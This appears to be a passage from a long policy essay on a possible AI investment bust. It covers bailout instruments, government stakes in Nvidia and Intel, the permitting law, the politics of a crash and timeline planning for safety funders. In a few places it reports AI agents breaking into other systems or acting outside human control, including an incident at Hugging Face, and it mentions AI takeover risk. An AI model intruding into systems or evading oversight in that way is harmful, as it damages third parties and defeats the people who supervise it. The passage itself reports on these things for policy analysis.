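| Loan | Lends public money | Taxpayers, for whatever the company can't repay |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to cover part of a private lender's loss | Taxpayers for the guaranteed part, the lender for the rest |
| Equity stake | Buys shares | Taxpayers and other shareholders, before any lender |
| Purchase commitment | Agrees to buy computing capacity | Taxpayers, if they pay for capacity they don't need |
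| Tax relief | Gives up revenue | Taxpayers have already paid, and investors bear the rest |
| Regulatory relief | Speeds up permits or weakens rules | Investors, though neighbours or electricity customers may bear other costs |

Loan guarantees look cheap when a government grants them. Under US budget law, the government records roughly the expected cost to taxpayers, minus any fees, instead of the full amount guaranteed. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion for a data centre, the government guarantees 80% of any loss, and the chance of default is 20%. If the owner defaults and the site sells for $4 billion, taxpayers bear $4.8 billion of the $6 billion loss and the bank bears $1.2 billion. The expected cost to taxpayers when the guarantee is granted is therefore 0.2 × $4.8 billion, or $0.96 billion.

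In a bust, defaults become more likely just as resale prices fall. With a 60% chance of default and a resale price of $2 billion, the expected cost to taxpayers is 0.6 × 0.8 × $8 billion, or $3.84 billion, four times the original estimate. The guarantee also gives the bank much less reason to check whether the site will find tenants, because under the original assumptions it cuts the bank's expected loss from $1.2 billion to $240 million.

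### From "backstop" to "no bailout"

The American debate began on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. Within hours she withdrew the remark and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

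Sam Altman also said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, but he confirmed that it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. In October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. On a $10 billion project, that credit would be worth $3.5 billion, whether or not anyone rented the chips. Friar's retraction therefore ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but left open tax credits and guarantees for chip factories.

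Critics thought the industry was already receiving some of that support. Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says 'We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout' of AI Industry* quotes Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who argued that government contracts and rule changes would protect AI companies if private demand fell. Long contracts could do that, but an agency is an ordinary customer if it needs the service and pays the market price.

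In July 2026, Altman discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). He presented this as a way for the public to share in AI's gains. Townhall's opinion article *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) objected that a company partly owned by the government would expect the government to save it.

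That article was a conservative endorsement of a Democratic proposal. On 29 October, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 other Democrats introduced a House resolution against AI bailouts. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* quotes the draft, which says Congress must refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies or financial institutions that face collapse because of their exposure to AI. The draft calls for help to go to the people a crash would harm. The resolution also rules out emergency lending, capital infusions and golden parachutes for executives, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff argued for the same policy in the Wall Street Journal in November and planned to introduce a Senate resolution after the Thanksgiving recess.

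The House resolution is non-binding, and lawmakers might break even a sincere promise in a panic. In September 2008, the House voted down the $700 billion bank rescue. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

After Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, under pressure from President Trump, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in the company. White House officials said people should take the idea seriously, and Nvidia's shares rose nearly 5%, according to NDTV Profit's *Should Take Seriously*. Charles (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned against the idea. Trump had not proposed a size or price for the stake.

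A government stake in a healthy company could expose taxpayers to weaker companies that it supports. Nvidia doesn't need rescuing. It earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to the conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz. But he also notes that Nvidia's accounts list guarantees that could require it to pay up to $118 billion if the companies it supports failed. A government that owned 10% of Nvidia would be indirectly exposed to up to $11.8 billion of those guarantees.

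### Is the permitting law a bailout?

Critics have called the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) an indirect bailout. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

The law covers pipelines, power plants and transmission lines as well as data centres. It gives opponents less time to challenge projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction (AP, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). New data centres must plan to pay for the extra electricity supply they need or build their own. The law also limits agencies' power to revoke permits (Hindustan Times, *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure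 projects*), so a later administration would find it harder to stop a project that this one approved.

Supporters of the energy permitting bill had reasons that have little to do with saving AI companies. US electricity prices have risen 39% in five years, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026), and new power lines could connect more solar and wind farms to cities. Democratic Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who co-wrote the bill, expects it to lower electricity bills, create over 100,000 jobs and greatly cut emissions. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it because they expect more gas plants and less say over what companies build. The major AI companies avoided taking a public position, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026).

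In *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (2026), former Federal Reserve governor Sarah Bloom Raskin and Kristina Karlsson make the most detailed comparison between the law and a bailout. They compare it to two acts of 1980 and 1982 that loosened the rules on failing savings-and-loan associations, which then took bigger risks. The eventual rescue cost taxpayers over $120 billion. But the associations took those risks with government-insured deposits, while BAAJA doesn't insure any loans, and faster permits don't help a company that has run out of customers.

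Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer make a stronger case about one clause. They point out that it only requires utilities to obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover their costs from a data centre's owner or operator, which is often a shell company with few assets. Suppose a data centre closes when a utility still has to recover $800 million of spending on power lines, and the assurances cover only $200 million. If regulators let the utility charge the remaining $600 million to a million customers, each pays $600. Households would then bear a loss that should have fallen on the data centre's investors. Regulators could prevent this by requiring cash deposits or a guarantee from the parent company.

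Other regulatory relief could affect AI safety more directly. According to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, the White House urged agencies on 12 November to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, describing the change as an update to ageing rules. If the limits cover AI developers, as the two critics expect, a developer whose agents broke into another company's systems would pay less for the damage and have less reason to prevent such break-ins. This would cost the Treasury nothing, so it may attract far less attention than a loan.

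### What the financial warnings count

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to measure circular financing in October 2026. According to Horowitz, it found 14 disclosed deals since 2023 that combined about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. These figures show how much money depends on the same few companies. They aren't estimates of losses, and adding them could count the same money twice, because a company may use the borrowed money to make the purchases it has promised.

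For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a developer that agrees to rent $30 billion of computing capacity from a neocloud. The neocloud borrows $20 billion against that contract and spends it on the chip maker's products. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its investment and probably some future sales, the neocloud loses its main tenant, and the lender may lose most of the loan. Two of these three companies may also have other commitments to meet.

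The traditional rule for emergency lending, which the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot set out, is to lend to solvent companies that have temporarily run out of cash. Circular deals would make that rule harder to apply because, as the European Central Bank has warned, they make real demand hard to gauge. In a bust, officials might have only a weekend to decide whether a neocloud had lost its lenders or its customers. If they wrongly decided it had lost only its lenders, they would be lending to a company that could never repay.

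### The case for a rescue and the case against

The most persuasive argument for a rescue is that it could prevent financial contagion, in which losses at one company cause others to fail. If pension funds, insurers and banks all sold AI debt at once, they might also stop lending to companies that had nothing to do with AI. But a central bank can prevent this without saving AI companies, by lending to solvent banks that hold AI debt and letting the neoclouds fail.

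AI could also become too important to fail, as banks were. In *If the AI bubble does burst*, Bhardwaj argues that a country whose hospitals, schools and courts depend on one AI company could not let it collapse. He puts the public cost of the last bank rescues at £23 billion in Britain and an estimated $498 billion in the United States. But hospitals depend on a working model more than on the company that owns it, and a bankrupt company can keep operating while a court finds a buyer. Sacks is confident that competitors would fill the gap, which is reasonable if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but less so if they all lose funding together.

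Others argue on national security grounds that a wave of failures would give China the lead in AI. Horowitz replies that this argument could excuse every company that borrowed too much. Security is a better reason to protect particular assets, such as model weights and large clusters, than to protect their investors. The government can already block many foreign acquisitions without paying anyone.

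A rescue's main drawback is moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. Investors may react to the prospect of a rescue long before a crisis. If lenders expecting a rescue cut the interest rate on a neocloud's $10 billion of debt from 18% to 8%, the neocloud would save $1 billion a year without the government paying anything. It could then build more data centres that customers might not need, while a rival that had borrowed carefully would gain much less.

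The effect on the AI race is harder to predict. Officials who justified a rescue by citing competition with China would probably want the company to move faster. In the race model described earlier, a leader can take more precautions when its closest rival fails, and rescuing that rival would remove the opportunity. But a developer that no longer feared bankruptcy would be under less pressure to release a model it had doubts about. A rescue would be more likely to improve safety if the money kept existing services running instead of funding a larger training run.

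### Who could approve one?

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. A rescue that needed new money from Congress would therefore be hard to pass without strict conditions.

Raskin worries more about help that needs no vote in Congress. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and she thinks the Trump administration could use it to reward its allies without asking for anything in return. Congress narrowed this power in 2010, so the Fed now needs the Treasury's approval, must lend through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and can't lend to an insolvent company. The Fed could still offer to lend against AI debt on terms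 that several companies met, but it couldn't lend to OpenAI alone. Congress could add safety conditions to such programmes in advance, when there would be time to write them properly.

### Would safety conditions hold?

A government that lent money to a developer could require it to submit its models to outside audits, protect their weights and report incidents promptly. It could also ask for compute. If a rescued data centre held 100,000 H100s, 5% of them running at 40% of their full speed would provide about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for about 60 academic training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

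Earlier rescues suggest that such conditions work only if the government can still withhold something.

| Rescue | Main conditions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, 2008–09 | Limits on dividends and executive pay | Large banks repaid early to escape the limits, and enforcement at others was weak |
| GM and Chrysler, 2008–09 | Government approval of plans to restructure | The government rejected the first plans and replaced GM's chief executive |
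| Intel, 2025 | Few, with the government as a mostly passive shareholder | The deal removed some conditions on earlier grants |

In the bank rescue, the Treasury did not require banks to lend more or, at first, to report how they used the money. In June 2009, it allowed ten large banks to repay $68 billion, which freed them from the rescue programme's pay limits. The weaker companies stayed under supervision, but the programme's inspector general found that the Treasury approved pay of at least $3 million in 2012 for more than half of the 69 top employees it reviewed at AIG, GM and Ally Financial. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that the perception that the Obama administration had saved bankers without holding them to account hampered it.

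An AI rescue could repeat the problem with early repayment. The strongest developer would repay first, and the audits required by the rescue would end just as that developer regained the means to train a larger model. Conditions meant to last would have to be in a law or a separate contract that stayed in force after repayment.

The car makers had less room to bargain because they needed more money every few weeks. The Obama administration rejected both companies' plans in March 2009, then financed them through bankruptcy, so shareholders and many creditors took heavy losses while the factories kept running. It also tied ownership to technical results. Fiat received 20% of Chrysler and could earn another 15% in three steps, one of which required a car that got 40 miles per gallon. Fiat completed all three. A government could similarly release an AI loan in instalments, each after outside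 experts confirmed that the developer had met a security standard. The test would have to be as hard to dispute as fuel economy, so a vague promise to develop AI responsibly would not be enough.

The US government's $8.9 billion investment in Intel is a poor model for safety policy. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a defence programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The government got about 10% of the company but no board seat, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or share in the profits from them. A similar deal with an AI developer would give the government an interest in the share price but little say over how the company trained its models.

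### When the regulator owns shares

The federal government owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), and critics warn that such holdings create conflicts of interest. A stake in Nvidia would create a very large one. Lau and colleagues report that the company lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned. A 10% shareholder would have lost $100 billion on paper. Officials considering stricter export controls or a pause in AI training would know that their decision could cause a similar loss.

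It is hard to show that government ownership of a company has changed a regulator's decisions. In 2010, when the Treasury owned much of GM, the federal car-safety regulator chose not to investigate airbags that had failed to open in some GM cars. In February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, GM began recalling cars with the underlying fault, a defective ignition switch that was eventually linked to 124 deaths. But the regulator had also declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, so ownership can't explain the whole failure.

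Regulators can also favour a company in which the government has no stake. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure. A government stake would give regulators another reason for leniency.

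The government could reduce the conflict by giving its shares to independent trustees, as it did with its stake in the insurer AIG in 2009, and by setting a date to sell them. It could also let outside auditors publish their findings on a rescued developer without approval from the department that manages the investment. These steps would make it harder for officials to hide a favour, though the public would still have a financial interest in the company.

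### Letting companies fail and buying the data centres

A government could also let overbuilt companies go bankrupt and buy some of their data centres for public research. Shareholders and lenders would take their losses, so the purchase would create much less moral hazard than a guarantee. It would also fit existing plans. Since 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI computing, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster.

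The price could be modest. In the earlier example of a defaulting neocloud, a lender sold repossessed chips for $12,000 each, and running one cost 50 cents an hour. At those prices, this is what 20,000 H100s would cost for three years of continuous use:

| Way of getting the chips (illustrative) | Three-year cost |
|---|---|
| Rent at November's price of $2.95 an hour | $1.55 billion |
| Rent at a third of that price | $517 million |
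| Buy from the lender and run them | $503 million |

Buying would cost far less than renting does now, but almost the same as renting would after a deep bust. A government that only wanted cheap compute could therefore rent it and avoid owning chips that soon become outdated. Ownership makes more sense when the site has a scarce grid connection, or when the research involves dangerous capabilities and needs tight security. Ownership would also keep a large cluster together.

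Creditors might still get a hidden subsidy. If the government paid $12,000 a chip when the next-highest bidder offered $10,000, creditors would gain $40 million on 20,000 chips. An open auction with a published maximum price would limit the subsidy. The Casar–Waters resolution opposes funds for failing companies. Buying chips from a bankrupt estate at market price is arguably different, though the resolution's sponsors might disagree.

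Public purchases would do little to stop a financial panic, because lenders would already have taken their losses. The government would also need money and staff ready before the auctions. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare for bailout demands before a crash. As part of that preparation, they could also set up a small purchasing fund and list suitable sites. Congress would have to decide in advance who could use the chips. The 20,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for hundreds of safety experiments or two frontier-sized training runs, and a government worried about falling behind China might be tempted to choose the training runs.

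## Would a downturn help or hurt the case for AI regulation?

A crash would also change how willing lawmakers are to regulate AI. Supporters of stricter rules disagree about whether it would make lawmakers more or less willing. Some expect a crash to weaken the companies that lobby against regulation, while others expect it to discredit the experts who call for regulation.

### Two predictions

Remmelt (2025) argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash could help the case for regulation. He coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a training programme. In his account, AI companies depend on outside money, and when it dries up, executives are busy saving their companies, journalists turn on them, and investors' losses add to public anger. He thinks campaigners could then, for a short period, win binding restrictions such as limits on compute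 and stronger product liability.

He doesn't expect AI safety researchers to lead the campaign, because people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI when AI looked like a failure. He wants funders to support a wider movement that is willing to use civil disobedience and includes artists, privacy advocates and environmentalists.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong doubted that a crash would weaken the companies so much. Knight Lee expected richer companies to buy the failed ones, people to keep using AI, and investors to accept losses on a bet they had known was risky. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that developers can cut training budgets quickly while cloud companies are stuck with their data centres, so cheaper compute might leave developers about as well off as before. Under another copy of Remmelt's post, Karthik Tadepalli predicted that the US government would support the industry. Remmelt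 replied that the failure of one leading developer would spread, because the whole industry relies on belief in future returns. He said he would reconsider if the government offered support on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act for semiconductors.

Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, expects a crash to hurt good policy. Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to 80,000 Hours. He argues as follows:

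1. Nobody can invest in the general idea that AI will be important. Investors have to buy chips, data centres or particular companies, and many of these bets conflict. For example, a few countries might run AI for the whole world, or every country might build its own capacity, but investors are paying for both.
2. As the future becomes clearer, some of these bets fail. Their prices fall even if AI is advancing as fast as ever.
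3. Nervous investors sell other AI assets too, and politicians conclude that the bubble has burst. AI companies rely on governments for permits, contracts and favourable rules, so the loss of political support drives prices down further.
4. Experts on advanced AI earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others did. A crash looks like proof that they were wrong, and policymakers stop listening to them.

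He thinks progress would continue through a downturn because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of compute. But policy on catastrophic risk would lose support, and populists would find it easier to dismiss serious claims about AI. His advice to experts who had tied their case to investment and rapid progress is to keep quiet for a while rather than explain what they had really meant.

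One of Leicht's readers thought the gap between AI progress and public perception of it would widen anyway, because most people would hardly notice a model improving from one-day to two-day tasks. Another, who had spent ten years in cryptocurrency, noted that US political support for that industry had reversed. Lost credibility may therefore be recoverable.

Both writers expect a crash to make warnings about powerful AI less persuasive and the public angry at the industry. They differ on whether that anger would produce useful laws. A ban on local data centres, for example, would slow the growth of compute but wouldn't require anyone to test a model or protect its weights.

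### What followed earlier crashes

*When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that AI went through busts, known as AI winters, in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could within twenty years. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and the council cut AI funding at most universities. US defence funding for open-ended AI research also shrank. British funding returned in the 1980s, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme.

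The next downturn began around 1987. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and companies found that expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain. For years afterwards, many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". But the technology kept improving, and by the late 1990s neural networks developed at Bell Labs were reading a substantial share of American cheques.

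This supports Leicht's view that experts can lose their standing while their field advances. But the experts who lost standing in the AI winters had mostly promised benefits to government funders. Few asked for laws against dangerous AI, so the AI winters can't show how lawmakers would treat people who had warned about risks.

Sarbanes-Oxley, the US corporate accounting law of 2002, is a better test of Remmelt's argument. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, and Congress passed no major reform during the first two years of the fall. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 exposed accounting fraud, but a bill was still moving slowly through the Senate when WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. President Bush signed the law five weeks later, after votes of 423–3 in the House and 99–0 in the Senate. It made executives certify their accounts and created a new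 body to oversee auditors. Voters and lawmakers were angry about fraud, so the law did little about the overinvestment in telecom networks.

The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. It came closer to addressing the causes of that crisis, with tighter rules on derivatives and bank capital, but left the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac largely unreformed. One of its main creations was a consumer finance agency that Elizabeth Warren had proposed in 2007. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency when the law passed, but they lost the House less than four months after President Obama signed it. In 2018, Congress exempted many mid-sized banks from the law's stricter supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, which had benefited from the exemption, failed in 2023.

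In both cases, lawmakers acted when they had identifiable wrongdoers or victims, a proposal to work from and enough votes. Falling prices alone did not lead them to act. Remmelt is therefore right that the opportunity can be short, but the resulting law is likely to address whatever harm the crash exposed. After an AI crash, that would probably be hidden debt, misleading accounts or electricity bills.

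In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) argues that Congress should prepare now, because lawmakers in a hurry shelve reforms that take time to design. According to Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Ramzanali sees a crash as a "significant policy opportunity". His proposals include prosecuting fraud, restricting circular financing, protecting workers and creating a new agency to regulate AI and digital markets. He would also separate AI development from data-centre ownership, much as the 1933 Glass-Steagall law separated commercial from investment banking (The Regulatory Review, *Preparing for the AI Bubble*). None of his eight headings is about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The new agency could take on safety duties later, but only if someone had already drafted them.

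### Share prices are weak evidence about AI

Critics of AI often combine a claim about investment with a claim about technology. In *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, MacCarthy (2025) argued that spending far exceeded any likely return and that models were "probably about as good as they are going to get". The second claim now looks wrong. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the month he wrote, at about five hours. By spring 2026, its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

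AI shares fell in autumn 2026 for reasons mostly unrelated to what models could do. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) linked the Nasdaq's 10% fall in the week ending 20 November to higher interest rates, the Democrats' election victory and the turmoil at Nvidia, which had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled from a year earlier. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, called the fall a verdict on how companies finance AI. Earlier that month, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed two MIT Technology Review reports on the same day, one that technology shares had lost almost $2.5 trillion and the other that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

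CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that tech stocks fell in September after AI developers themselves warned that AI was advancing too fast.

An example with made-up probabilities shows how much an observer should learn from a crash. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is stalling. A large fall in AI shares has a 50% chance of happening in a year when progress stalls and a 30% chance in a year when it doesn't. After seeing such a fall, she should put the chance of a stall at

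(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 29%

If she then sees models do much better on a reliable test, she has much stronger evidence than the share price gave her. Such a result has a 10% chance during a stall and an 80% chance otherwise, so her estimate of the chance of a stall should fall to about 5%.

Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* uses the bubble to dismiss warnings about extinction and mass job losses, much as Leicht predicted critics would. But Scherer also accepts that a crash is likely even if AI eventually transforms the economy, because many data-centre loans fall due within a few years. By his own argument, a crash wouldn't show that the warnings were wrong. Safety advocates make the opposite mistake when they cite investment during a boom as proof that powerful AI is coming, because they then can't easily dismiss a later fall in investment.

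### Elections and lobbying in 2026

*Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states in November 2026, all but one of which led to restrictions. The average margin was 49 percentage points, and strongly Republican and strongly Democratic towns both voted for bans. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) counts 44 restrictive measures, 21 of them in Ohio.

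Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The economy and the cost of living ranked higher. Most complaints about data centres concerned electricity bills, water, noise and land, so the result doesn't show that voters were worried about catastrophic risk.

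AI companies and their investors lost many of these contests despite having plenty of money. Opponents of data centres estimated that the industry had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Money had more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI rules, spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. The two largest AI groups then mostly withdrew. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

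According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, which favours stricter rules, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the elections, though not only on AI.

A crash would reduce political money on both sides. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised. Without Anthropic, that group would have had $40 million, about a third of the $125 million available to Leading the Future. Remmelt's argument depends on a crash hurting the industry's lobbying more than its opponents' campaigning. That is plausible for local volunteers, who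 need little money, but not for a group that depends on an AI company for funding.

The White House remains the main obstacle to strong federal rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 his administration proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to write lighter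 rules that Trump might sign.

Some Republicans do want AI legislation. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, so that it leaves stricter state laws in place and adds audits of AI systems that help build new models. States can also act without Congress, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships.

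So far, 2026 doesn't fit either prediction well. Voters turned against data centres before the worst of the sell-off, and one analyst told AFP that the election had "turned the tide" for AI shares (*Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*, The Standard, 2026), so politics partly caused the fall. Safety advocates also won seats during the sell-off instead of losing credibility. But no major developer has failed, so 2026 is evidence only of what happens when share prices fall.

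### If the boom continues

An overshoot would make the economy depend more on AI, which could make national governments slower to restrict it. According to Ramzanali, AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, and seven technology companies made up 35% of the stock market. A worker with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund tracking the whole market would have had $35,000 in those companies. A safety rule that cut the companies' value by 10% would cost that worker $3,500 immediately, while its benefit might be preventing a disaster, which the worker would never see. Politicians find that trade-off hard to defend, and the companies would have more money to spend opposing the rule.

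Building more data centres also creates more opponents. Texas Governor Greg Abbott called his state the future "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, then said in 2026 that it would stop issuing data-centre permits as opposition grew. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. An overshoot might therefore produce strict local limits on data centres but weak national rules on AI models. After a crash, dependence on AI could also delay national rules if officials feared that new restrictions would deepen a recession.

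### Safety claims that don't depend on the market

Advocates can protect their credibility by basing claims on what models have done in tests or real incidents, rather than on predicted dates or company valuations.

| Claim | If AI shares crash | If the boom continues |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do most office work by 2028 | Critics treat it as refuted | It can still fail in 2028 |
| Investors are spending $1 trillion, so powerful AI must be close | It loses its only evidence | It persuades people for a poor reason |
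| Mythos Preview succeeded on about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours | Still true | Still true, but soon out of date |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Still true | Still true |
| Any model that can break into well-defended systems must meet a set security standard | Costs little if no model can | Applies as soon as one can |

Legislators already seem to respond to incidents. Giella reports that concern about agents acting outside human control has renewed calls for stricter oversight, and one advocacy group is citing it to push for an incident-reporting bill and an AI "kill switch" bill. Arguments based on incidents depend on reliable records, because without them a company can dispute or hide what happened. Mandatory incident reporting would therefore strengthen the case for later laws, as well as being useful in itself.

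Measured capabilities can't fully replace forecasts, because governments need time to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. A conditional rule like the one in the table's last row avoids part of this problem. Its supporters only have to argue that a dangerous capability is possible and that the rule would impose little burden if that capability never arrived. They could make the same argument the day after a crash, rather than going quiet as Leicht suggests.

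## How can a funder or policymaker plan without knowing which will happen?

A conditional rule lets lawmakers prepare for a danger without forecasting its date, but the value of most AI safety spending depends on when the danger arrives. A test that evaluators build this winter is useful next spring, while a doctoral student who starts next autumn may not contribute until 2031. A funder has to choose between them before knowing whether a bust will make the student the better investment or an overshoot will favor the test.

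### Short timelines or long ones?

In AI safety, "timelines" are forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to transform society. Researchers disagree about which timelines are likely and about which ones their work could affect most.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued for long-term investment in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in 2014, when surveyed experts expected human-level AI around 2040. He thought early research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might address the wrong danger. But an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of later work.

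Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that only people working now can help if AI comes early. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumed, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done, so an extra unit of work is worth less when more people will contribute. He compared work on early and late AI as follows:

value of early-AI work / value of late-AI work = *P* × *N* × *R*

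*P* is the probability of early AI divided by that of late AI. *N* compares how relevant today's work would be in the two cases, and *R* is how many times more work the problem would receive if AI came late. His colleagues' median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made work on early AI 3.3 times as valuable as work on late AI. His second model, which assumes that today's work also attracts more work later, made work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. One colleague's guess of 1.4 for *R* is low enough to reverse the first result too.

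A bust would lower *P* by making early AI less likely, and it could lower *R* by driving away donors and researchers who would otherwise have joined later. If both halved, the ratio would fall from 3.3 to about 0.8, slightly in favour of long-term work.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and reaches different conclusions for researchers and funders. Its two authors estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be 29% or 54% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. A researcher should therefore plan for 2027 only if she could reduce the risk of AI takeover by roughly that much more if automation came then. They think experienced researchers often could, but funders probably couldn't,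 because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. They admit they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

A career example on the blog Multiplier shows how much the answer depends on such weights. Someone can start a policy job in 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that makes her 40% more effective until 2036. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. Starting the job right away therefore scores 15 + 45 = 60. Taking the degree first means missing the early decisions but scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × 45 = 63. If work before 2029 counts three times as much because fewer people are doing it, starting right away scores 90 and the degree still scores 63. On these weights, the degree would be the better choice only if a slowdown cut the share of decisions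 before 2029 to below 6%.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, leans towards planning for short timelines, partly because people can switch to long-term plans later if AI is slow to arrive. That works for a team of evaluators, which can change projects within months, but not for training researchers or building a movement, where lost years are hard to recover, as Delaney acknowledges. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that work on short timelines has real advantages, but he rejected advice to do only work that produces results within a year or two. He wants people to specialise in different time horizons. For a foundation, which can pay for several kinds of work at once, Ord's advice is better than planning for one date.

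### A choice between three projects

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of three projects. The values below are invented and measure how much each project reduces the risk of serious harm.

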